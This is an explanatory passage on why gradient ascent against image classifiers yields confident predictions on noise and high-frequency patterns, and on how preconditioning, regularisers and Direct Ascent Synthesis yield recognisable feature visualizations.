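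Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether confident mistakes require a search. They fed 10,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any class got more than 50%. A maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, made none. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from noise produced a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, though only 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class. They concluded that thousands of generations of evolution are more than is needed, except perhaps on ImageNet.

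The digit result is less serious than it sounds, because these samples are not valid images. Pixel values in that dataset run from 0 to 1, and about two in three values drawn from a standard Gaussian fall outside this range.

The linear account also faces a direct objection, because a deep network that sets negative numbers to zero is linear only in pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a photograph and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that moving in the adversarial direction crosses into new pieces more often than moving in random directions. This refutes the claim that one linear piece covers the whole change. The accumulation argument doesn't depend on that claim, because gradient ascent recomputes the gradient after every step. The score only has to be roughly linear over each small step, and the gains add up even if the direction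 changes along the way.

Linearity is hard to give up because it is also useful. The radial basis function network also had low confidence on real digits, averaging 60.6%. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, though its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Attempts to train deeper networks with similar units resulted in high training error.

### Confidence is a comparison

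Because the softmax compares logits, the worked example would have ended at the same 99.3% if the other 999 logits had fallen by 11.8 instead. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that the classes were no longer compared, the maxout network's error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%. This suggests that the comparison accounts for a good part of the false confidence on that dataset, but that much of it remains without it.

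The softmax also ignores anything that all logits have in common. Add the same quantity $g(x)$ to every logit, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{s_c}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{s_k}} = p_c$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the $g$ added to every logit can be any function of the image. Adding it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla s_c$ to $\nabla s_c + \nabla g$, but leaves the probabilities, the training loss and the gradient of the loss the same. If $g$ had an enormous peak at a picture of a giraffe, gradient ascent on the logit for "bell pepper", or for any other class, could end at the giraffe, even though the network would classify every image exactly as before.

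*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates something similar for heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that matter for a class. An alteration to VGG19, a standard network, left its probabilities unchanged but made heatmaps computed from logits highlight the upper left corner, whatever the photograph showed. Heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. This alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could in principle also end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients.

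*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gives better pictures than maximising probabilities, even though training does not fix the logits' gradients and the reasoning above favours probabilities. A probability's gradient depends on the chosen logit's gradient minus a weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so any shared $\nabla g$ cancels and the search depends only on what the network uses to classify. But a search on a probability can succeed by suppressing rival classes, which a search on a logit cannot, and its gradient nearly vanishes once the probability is close to 1. With 999 equal rivals, a lead of 11.8 in the logit gives a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 16.1 gives 99.99%, after which further evidence for the class makes almost no difference. A logit has no such ceiling, which may be part of the reason it gives better pictures.

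Srinivas and Fleuret offer another reason. If one treats $e^{s_c(x)}$ as proportional to a density $p(x \mid c)$, the classifier contains an implicit generative model, and gradient ascent on the logit climbs to one of its peaks. They suspected that logit gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density matches the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with an added term that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and more useful for explaining the network, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Worsening the match had the opposite effect on the gradients. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this match by accident.

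If the implicit density does match the real one, it can do so only near the photographs. A density that matched everywhere would peak at pictures of bell peppers, but naive gradient ascent finds static. Even a good picture of a peak describes the implicit generative model, so it may be of limited use for explaining how the network classifies, as Srinivas and Fleuret say.

### Using the spare freedom to model images

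Because ordinary training leaves $g$ open, another training objective can put it to use. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{s_k(x)} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the density add up to 1. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit now matters, because it raises or lowers the density of the image. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to classify photographs and to give them high density at the same time, and called the result JEM.

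They then ran a test close to the one that Nguyen and colleagues could not run. Starting from noise, they changed an image to raise the probability of "car" until it passed 90%. With an ordinary classifier, the image was still unstructured noise at that point, but with JEM it had developed features of cars. JEM was not a much weaker classifier, as it classified 92.9% of test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

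This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it isn't clear that modelling $p(x)$ itself helped. In principle, JEM could have learned the density entirely through $g$, which would have left its confidence on noise unchanged. Its training also includes a search much like the one in the test. At each step, the computer takes noise or an earlier synthetic image, follows the gradient to raise its density, and then adjusts the weights so that the result scores lower and real photographs score higher. JEM had therefore trained against many images produced by gradient ascent. Its density alone is a mediocre guide to whether an image is like the training data, ranking a CIFAR-10 photograph above a house number 67% of the time, where 50% is chance (the figure for Glow is 5%). The test shows results for only one class and one search, so JEM may still classify some unrecognisable images as cars.

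### Far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very broad class of networks unavoidably makes high-confidence predictions far enough from the training data. ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear operations divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant.

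Pick an input $x$ and scale it up by a factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the logit of class $k$ is

$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. One class has the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its confidence therefore approaches 100%. With two classes, slopes of 3 and 2 and no constants, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$.

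The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Ordinary trained networks almost certainly meet this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax is a common fix for overconfidence, but it does not help here because the top logit's lead still grows without limit. Radial basis function networks instead give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data.

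But pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They measured the factor $\alpha$ by which uniform random noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the scaled noise to the range 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence on every dataset.

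Clipping keeps the scaled image within the permitted range but changes it a great deal. At a factor of 8.1, any value above about 0.12 becomes 1, so seven values in eight are at full brightness. The clipped image is no longer on the line that the theorem covers, so its high confidence is a separate, empirical finding.

Their other experiments tested networks on valid images. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for smoothed noise rescaled to the permitted range, and for the same kind of noise after 200 gradient steps to raise the confidence. Together, the steps changed no pixel value by more than 0.3. The last two columns are for networks also trained to be uncertain, either on noise or on noise that gradient steps had already altered to make the network as confident as possible.

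| Dataset | Ordinary network, noise | Ordinary network, optimised noise | Trained on noise, optimised noise | Trained on worst-case noise, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46.3% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

The ordinary networks were already far too confident about plain noise, and a limited search found inputs that made them nearly certain. Training on plain noise reduced their confidence on it to chance level, but gave little protection against the search on three of the four datasets. Training on worst-case noise protected them and hardly changed test error.

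All of these are ReLU networks, so the theorem also covers the protected ones. On CIFAR-10, the protected network still reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was scaled up enough, but the median factor needed was 45.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary network. After the noise was clipped to valid pixel values, only 3.4% of the protected network's images got more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% of the ordinary network's. The architecture makes false confidence inevitable for some inputs, but whether it occurs on noise with valid pixel values depends heavily on training. The protection was weaker on SVHN, where half of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence.

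## Why the search ends in high-frequency patterns

Gradient ascent nearly always ends in fine-grained noise, and not in, say, a blurry smear, because the gradient contains a lot of fine detail and naive gradient ascent adds this detail directly to the pixels. The classifier's confidence far from its training data explains why there are many unrecognisable images for the search to find, but not why the ones it finds are noisy.

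### Fine detail in photographs and in noise

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The spatial frequency $k$ of a wave is the number of cycles that fit across the image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the wave at $k = 1$ brightens and darkens once from one side to the other. The wave at $k = 112$ alternates between light and dark from each pixel to the next, the finest pattern the grid can represent.

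Photographs consist mostly of low-frequency waves, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same stretch of sky, wall or fur. As a rule of thumb, the amplitude of a wave with frequency $k$ in photographs is proportional to $1/k$, so its power, the amplitude squared, is proportional to $1/k^2$. White noise has a flat spectrum, meaning every wave has the same expected power.

A two-dimensional image has many more fine waves than coarse ones, because the number of waves near frequency $k$ grows in proportion to $k$. In white noise, the waves between $k = 56$ and $k = 112$ therefore hold $1 - (56/112)^2 = 75\%$ of the power. In an image whose power falls as $1/k^2$, each doubling of frequency contains the same amount of power, so this range holds only $\ln 2 / \ln 112 \approx 15\%$.

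A gradient can fill a picture with noise even if it doesn't favour high frequencies. If its spectrum is flat, three quarters of every step goes into high-frequency detail, which makes up about a seventh of the variation in a photograph.

### Ripples from strided layers

Some layers of a convolutional network shrink the image. A layer with stride 2 applies its filter at every second position, which halves the width and height of the output. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, pointed out that such layers can add a regular ripple to the gradient.

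One row of pixels is enough to see it. Take the filter (1, 1, 1) with stride 2:

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \quad y_2 = x_3 + x_4 + x_5, \quad y_3 = x_5 + x_6 + x_7$$

and let the unit's response be the sum of all the outputs. Pixel $x_3$ appears in two outputs and $x_4$ in only one, so brightening $x_3$ raises the response twice as fast. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. That is a constant 1.5 plus a wave of height 0.5 that alternates at every pixel, the highest frequency possible. With stride 1, every interior pixel would appear in three outputs and the gradient would be flat. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern.

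The ripple affects the same pixels at every step, so it builds up over a run, whereas random errors would partly cancel. The artefacts became weaker when Odena and colleagues shifted the image to a different position at each step.

A filter whose width is a multiple of the stride covers all pixels equally often, but its weights can still cause the ripple. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1, applied with stride 2. Every pixel falls under the filter once, yet one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get +1. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 filter with stride 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through it.

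Max-pooling, another common way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the pixel that held this value. That pixel varies with the image, so the resulting pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Average pooling divides the gradient equally within the window. Deep networks stack several shrinking layers. ResNet-50 halves the image five times, so its gradient can contain ripples that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

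The derivative that produces these ripples is exact. In the example, $x_3$ really does affect the response twice as much as $x_4$. The ripples appear because the network gives some pixels more weight than their neighbours, for reasons unrelated to the content of the image, and gradient ascent changes those pixels more.

### How much of the noise comes from striding

The most direct evidence comes from image generators trained with the gradient of a second network, a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Odena and colleagues found that the generated images had a strong pattern repeating every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. Training a generator differs from searching over pixels, but a network's gradient shapes the picture in both cases.

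Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, followed the gradient backwards through ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG16, and measured at each layer how quickly its amplitude falls with frequency. The share of high frequencies jumped at each downsampling layer. Networks with random weights had nearly the same profile, so training can't be the main reason for the jumps. Replacing the downsampling layers with average pooling clearly reduced the fine detail in the gradient.

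Muzellec and colleagues attribute the high-frequency patterns mostly to max-pooling. Their ResNet-50 experiment can't establish this, because they replaced the network's strided convolutions at the same time as its max-pooling. VGG16 gives clearer evidence, since it shrinks the image only by max-pooling, and switching to average pooling helped there too. Max-pooling with stride 1 added less high-frequency content than with stride 2, though increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

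They also argue that the high frequencies are uninformative, because the gradient predicted the network's response to a small change in the image almost as well after they were removed. That result depends on which changes are tested. Gradient ascent moves the image along the gradient itself, so the rise from a small step is proportional to the gradient's squared length, which is a sum over all frequencies. The high frequencies contribute their full share of that rise, so they are informative for this search.

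The ReLU's sharp corner at zero also adds fine detail to the gradient, as shrinking layers do. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-based Explanations*, trained networks that were identical except that the ReLU was replaced with versions that bend smoothly at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet at two image sizes, a smoother bend gave a gradient with less high-frequency content. The strides were the same throughout, so they can't account for the difference. A plausible mechanism is that a ReLU passes on either the whole gradient or none of it, so the gradient can jump between two neighbouring positions whose inputs are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the corner.

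Vision transformers complicate this account because their gradients differ in how much high-frequency content they have. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured gradients on 200 photographs for 12 networks and calculated what share of the spectrum lies above half the maximum frequency. They summed the logarithms of amplitudes, so the score is not a share of power. A flat spectrum would score about 0.5. ResNet-50 scored 0.55, VGG16 0.50 and ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, 0.57. The transformer ViT-B/16 had the lowest score of any ordinarily trained network, 0.37, but another transformer, Swin-B, scored 0.55.

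This roughly fits the striding explanation. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and applies the same filters to each, which is equivalent to one convolution with stride 16 and no overlap. It does not shrink the image again. Swin-B starts with smaller patches and merges neighbouring ones several times. InceptionV3, a convolutional network, fits less well because it has many strided and pooling layers but scored only 0.39.

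Striding and pooling put fine detail into the gradient, but they may not be the largest source of it in newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, generated ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ViT and averaged their spectra. These images had far more power at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, although the search was designed to limit high frequencies. They saw no such excess with VGG, which has five max-pooling layers and should have shown a larger excess than the ViT if shrinking layers were the main cause. These results may differ from the gradient measurements because those were made on photographs, while the search soon moves far away from any photograph.

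### Steepest depends on how one measures distance

The gradient's fine detail ends up in the picture only because of how the search uses the gradient. The gradient is the direction in which the response rises fastest only under one way of measuring how far the image has moved.

For a small change $d$, the response rises by about $g \cdot d$, where $g$ is the gradient. Scaling up $d$ scales up this estimate, so "steepest" means the largest rise for a change of fixed size. Size is usually measured by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and the best change is then proportional to $g$. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. Under that measure, the best change moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, in the direction given by the sign of $g$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of step on their 3s and 7s.

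Both distances treat pixels as unrelated. A change of a given L2 size counts the same whether it shades the picture gradually or alternates from pixel to pixel, though photographs vary a lot in the first way and very little in the second. A third distance divides the change in each wave by that wave's usual amplitude in photographs. *Feature Visualization* uses the term "decorrelated" for the space in which this is the Euclidean distance.

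Suppose that the gradient on a row of four pixels is (4, −1, 4, −1), which is a constant 1.5 plus an alternating wave of height 2.5. Suppose also that the alternating wave is typically half as strong in photographs as the constant. The steepest directions are then:

| Distance | Steepest direction | Constant part | Alternating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (4, −1, 4, −1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
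| Decorrelated | (2.1, 0.9, 2.1, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.6 |

All three changes raise the response. The L2 step adds mostly flicker, the L∞ step adds only flicker, and the decorrelated step brightens the whole row with a mild ripple. Olah and colleagues saw the same order on a real network, where the L∞ direction had more high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient and the decorrelated direction had less. An L∞ step doesn't always have more high-frequency content than the gradient. If the gradient is 2, 1, 2, 1, all the signs are positive, so the L∞ step would change every pixel equally and have no ripple.

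Rescaling the whole gradient does not help, because it changes how far the image moves at each step but not the direction. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) divided the gradient by its length at each step when they visualised networks that control robot arms. They also blurred and shifted the image during the search, but their pictures still had some high-frequency patterns, which they attributed to strided convolutions.

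### Preconditioning

A search can take decorrelated steps by storing the image in different coordinates and following the ordinary gradient in those coordinates. This change of coordinates is a preconditioner, meaning that it alters the direction of steepest ascent but not the objective or its maxima.

Let $F$ be the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves lengths, and let $S$ multiply the wave at frequency $k$ by a positive number $S_k$. Write the image as

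$$x = F^{-1} S z$$

and let the search adjust $z$ instead of $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $S F \nabla a$, where $\nabla a$ is the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels. One step of gradient ascent is therefore

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, S F \nabla a$$

and it moves the image by

$$\Delta x = F^{-1} S \left( \eta\, S F \nabla a \right) = \eta\, F^{-1} S^2 F \nabla a$$

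The scale appears twice, once when the gradient passes back from pixels to $z$ and again when the new $z$ becomes an image. With $S_k = 1/k$, a wave at frequency 32 moves $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times less than an equally strong wave at frequency 1. (The average brightness, at $k = 0$, needs a finite scale of its own, for example the same as at $k = 1$.)

The preconditioner does not move the maxima. Since no $S_k$ is zero, every image corresponds to exactly one $z$, with the same response, so if no nearby image gives a higher response, no nearby $z$ does either. A penalty on high frequencies, by contrast, changes the objective, so a noisy image that was a maximum may no longer be one. With a preconditioner, high frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them for long enough.

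Colours need similar treatment. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs, and a search that treats them as independent produces garish colours. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix $C$ of the three colours in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition to find a triangular matrix $L$ with $L L^\top = C$. They wrote each pixel's colour as $L u$ and searched over $u$. By the same derivation, a step moves the colour by $\eta\, C g$. With two colours of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes (1.9, 1.9), while a gradient of (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other, becomes (0.1, −0.1), so the change in brightness is 19 times the change in hue.

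The Fourier scaling plays the same role for spatial patterns as $C$ does for colour. If $S_k$ is the typical amplitude of wave $k$ in photographs, then $S_k^2$ is that wave's variance, and each step multiplies the gradient along the wave by this variance. The Fourier transform suits this scaling because neighbouring pixels are correlated to much the same degree everywhere in an image, which makes the waves roughly uncorrelated with one another.

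For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the search ran for 2,560 steps in these coordinates with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program also padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Most of the published pictures therefore show the combined effect of the preconditioner and these transformations.

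Their optimiser, Adam, divides the step for each coordinate by the recent size of its gradient, so all the entries of $z$ move at similar speeds. This removes one of the two factors of $S$, so a wave at frequency 32 moves about 32 times less than one at frequency 1, rather than 1,024 times less. By the same reasoning, Adam on raw pixels acts much like L∞ ascent. A pixel search that uses Adam probably gives noisier pictures than plain gradient steps would, which makes the preconditioner look somewhat better by comparison.

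### Faster, or somewhere else?

Olah and colleagues thought the preconditioned pictures looked much better and developed faster, though they warned that a fair comparison is difficult because the best settings differ. The pixel search used the same network weights and objective, so at least some of the noise in its pictures comes from the choice of coordinates. This is good evidence for the claim about selection, but it is incomplete because the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and the claim also requires recognisable pictures to score about as highly as noisy ones.

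"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also changes which maximum it reaches. Without the preconditioner, the results kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so the search was still moving slowly and might eventually have reached the same maximum. But the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularisers turned off, so it may also change where the search ends.

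The second observation is weaker than it looks. Take a response with a single peak,

$$a = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v - 1)^2$$

where $u$ is the strength of a wave at frequency 1 and $v$ that of a wave at frequency 32. The best image contains both at full strength. Start from zero with a step size of 0.01. After 500 ordinary steps, both waves have reached 99% of their final strength. After 500 preconditioned steps with $S_k = 1/k$, the coarse wave has reached 99% and the fine one 0.5%, and the fine wave would need about 470,000 steps to catch up. Anyone who stopped at 500 would see a smooth picture and might think that the search had found a different maximum, when there is only one.

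Real networks have many peaks, so a preconditioner can change which one the search reaches. If the search could climb from the starting image to either a noisy peak or a recognisable one, slowing down the fine waves can lead it to the recognisable one. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists making optimisation easier and changing which solution the search finds as separate effects of changing coordinates, and both probably occur.

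In ViT, the preconditioner seems only to delay the noise. Fel and colleagues, whose method fixes the amplitude of every wave instead, say that high frequencies eventually appear in very deep models despite the preconditioner. A more direct test would be to take a finished preconditioned picture and continue with naive steps. If the picture filled with noise while the response kept climbing, the preconditioner had only delayed the noise. If the response levelled off and the picture stayed recognisable, the search had found a separate local maximum.

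### The same strides, a smoother gradient

Networks made robust by adversarial training provide a test of the architectural explanation, because they can have exactly the same strided layers as ordinary networks. If striding were enough to make the gradient noisy, their gradients should be noisy too.

Robust networks have much smoother gradients. In Jiang and Chen's measurements, two robust versions of ResNet-50 scored 0.31 and 0.35, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary version. A robust ViT-B scored 0.17, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary one. Naive gradient ascent on robust networks also tends to give recognisable pictures, so the smoother gradient seems to matter for the search.

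These networks still have ripples inside them. Herdt and colleagues replaced every strided convolution after the first with a path that shrinks the image smoothly, and trained the new paths to reproduce the old outputs. Accuracy only fell from 76.15% to 76.05% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 57.89% to 57.86% for a robust one. The total variation of the gradient in the hidden layers, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring positions, fell by 8.2% in the ordinary network and 14.1% in the robust one. A simpler fix is to average each gradient with copies of itself shifted by one pixel, which cancels a 2, 1, 2, 1 ripple exactly. This cut the variation by 13.2% and 18.7% respectively.

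By this measure, the robust network has at least as much of the checkerboard pattern in its hidden layers as the ordinary one. Its earlier layers presumably smooth most of it out before the gradient reaches the pixels. This is possible in principle. Odena and colleagues noted that layers with stride 1 can dampen the pattern, and that a network could learn weights that balance it out. Ordinary training does little to push a network towards such weights, because photographs contain little of the fine detail to which the pattern makes the network sensitive.

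## Regularisers, constraints and learned image priors

A preconditioner changes the direction of each step but does not change the objective. Most methods for getting recognisable pictures lower the score of images that look unnatural, or allow only images that look natural by some standard. The resulting picture may therefore not be the one that makes the unit respond most strongly.

With a regulariser $R$, the search looks for

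$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ a(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the penalty as a guess about $p(x)$, the probability of an image. If $a$ is the logarithm of the confidence in a class, $R(x) = -\log p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the winner is the most probable image of that class under the guess. Naive gradient ascent amounts to guessing that all images are equally likely, static and photographs alike. A better guess gives more natural pictures, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the network or the guess is responsible for what they show.

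### Penalties on contrast and fine detail

The L2 penalty assumes only that pixel values stay near the average. It is $R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, where $x$ is the difference from the average training photograph. In practice the search shrinks the picture slightly at each step:

$$x \leftarrow (1 - \gamma)\,x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

This removes extreme pixel values, but it also suppresses genuine contrast, such as a zebra's stripes. It doesn't specifically target noise, because it penalises a fine ripple exactly as much as a broad shadow of the same strength. It may help recognisability indirectly, because patterns that keep recurring in the gradient build up while passing ones disappear. With $\gamma = 0.01$, half of any step's contribution has faded after 69 more steps.

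In the appendix to "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled", Nguyen and colleagues repeated their gradient ascent on AlexNet with three sets of penalties. With L2 alone ($\gamma = 0.01$), the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence was 98.591%, whereas the unpenalised runs stopped at 99.99%. For the second set, they reduced $\gamma$ to 0.001, blurred the image slightly after each step and set the faintest 20% of pixels to zero. For the third, they took smaller steps and blurred more. Shrinking and blurring don't depend on the step size, so smaller steps gave the penalties far more weight. Many classes then never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer.

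Since the network is the same throughout, these runs support the claim about selection. Even with the L2 penalty, the average confidence is well above 86.7%, the median for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. It is less certain whether the clearer pictures score as highly as the noisy ones, because the softmax turns large differences in score into small differences in confidence near 100%. A confidence of 99.99% corresponds to log-odds of 9.2, and 98.591% to 4.2. The researchers also judged recognisability by eye.

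Total variation targets noise directly by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

A row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a variation of 1. The penalty removes pixel-level noise, but it also tends to smooth away fur, grass and other real texture. It leaves sharp edges intact, because a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 has the same variation as a sudden jump. Some versions square the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a jump adds 1 to the penalty while a ramp in five equal steps adds only 0.2, and edges become soft.

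Blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect. For example, a blur might replace each pixel in a row with 90% of its own value plus 5% of each neighbour's. This multiplies a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel by 0.8 and a wave that repeats every four pixels by 0.9, but barely shrinks the coarsest wave. If every gradient step adds one unit of each wave, the alternating wave levels off at 5 units, since $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$. The four-pixel wave levels off at 10, and the coarsest could grow to about 25,000. More steps would not change these limits, whereas with a preconditioner fine detail can eventually catch up with coarse detail.

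Smoothing fades fine details, such as a cat's whiskers, along with noise of the same width. Fel and colleagues object to it for this reason and call the validity of the resulting images debatable. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, keeps edges better.

### Pictures that survive being moved

Instead of penalising an image for how it looks, a search can require that the unit's response survives small changes. At each step the computer shifts, scales or rotates the picture at random before passing it through the network. The objective becomes an average over these transformations $\tau$:

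$$x^* = \arg\max_x \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a(\tau(x)) \right]$$

This weakens the ripples from strided layers, because a ripple that raises the response in one position may lower it after a shift of one pixel. The method assumes only that an object in a photograph remains the same object when it moves a little.

Some genuine detail is also lost, especially near the border. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 112 pixels from the centre by about 10 pixels but hardly moves a point near the centre, so fine lines near the border have to withstand much larger shifts. If a unit responds to a pattern only at one exact position or angle, the average understates how specific that response is.

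Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that no number of them was enough on recent architectures.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, combine random transformations with a different way of storing the picture. They start from a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and search for an image whose CLIP embedding has a high cosine similarity to the caption's. Neither CLIP nor any other network receives extra training. The image is a sum of components at many resolutions:

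$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\left( \sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

Each $P_r$ is a colour picture of $r \times r$ pixels, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224. The program enlarges them all to full size, adds them up and applies the tanh, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The search adjusts every $P_r$ at once.

The earlier four-pixel gradient (4, −1, 4, −1), with its constant of 1.5 and its ripple of height 2.5, shows why this helps. Suppose, ignoring the tanh, that the row is the sum of components with one, two and four values, each enlarged to four pixels by copying its values. The single value affects all four pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the pixel gradients, 6, and a step adds 6 to every pixel. Each value in the two-value component affects two pixels and has a gradient of 3, so the step adds another 3 everywhere. The four-value component adds the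 original gradient. The total is (13, 8, 13, 8), so the smooth part has grown sevenfold, from 1.5 to 10.5, while the ripple still has a height of 2.5.

For their main experiments, Fort and Whitaker took 100 plain gradient steps. At each step they averaged the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the picture, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. The results are recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and flags, although quality varies between runs and captions.

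The sum of components changes only the route. The largest component can produce every image on its own, so the smaller ones neither add images nor exclude any, and the score depends only on the finished picture. The sum is thus a preconditioner. But the complete method also changes the goal, since its pictures must keep their score when shifted and covered in noise, and must suit three models at once. (Fort and Whitaker say that one model is enough and that the other two help only slightly.)

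Fort and Whitaker's ablation separates changes to the goal from changes to the search's route fairly well. A plain pixel search gives an adversarial-looking pattern. Adding the transformations and the three models produces some structure, but not a coherent picture. Adding the sum of components as well makes the picture look natural. The last two pictures have the same goal, so the difference between them comes from the route the search takes. This supports the claim about selection, but the comparison consists of only three pictures judged by eye, without their similarity scores. The search also ran for only 100 steps, so noise might still take over in a longer run. Fort and Whitaker also found that the sum and the transformations only work together, so changing the route isn't enough by itself.

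They also report that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as $1/f^2$, as in photographs, and take this as a sign that the method guides the search towards natural images. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sum of components could produce such a spectrum from noise. Components with $r$ above about $2k$ can represent a wave of frequency $k$, and each multiplies that wave's step by about $(224/r)^2$. If the sum includes every whole-number resolution, the total is

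$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224} \left( \frac{224}{r} \right)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2k}$$

for coarse waves. The amplitude of each step then falls roughly as $1/k$ and its power as $1/k^2$, even if the gradient has a completely flat spectrum. The picture would have natural proportions of coarse and fine detail whether or not it showed a volcano.

The sum of components contains no photographs and nothing about volcanoes, so the information about what a volcano looks like must come from CLIP. Some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason. This also suggests that the models contribute much of the result, since the sum and the transformations can be the same for all of them. But a failed search is difficult to interpret, because the model may lack the information or its gradient may just be harder to follow.

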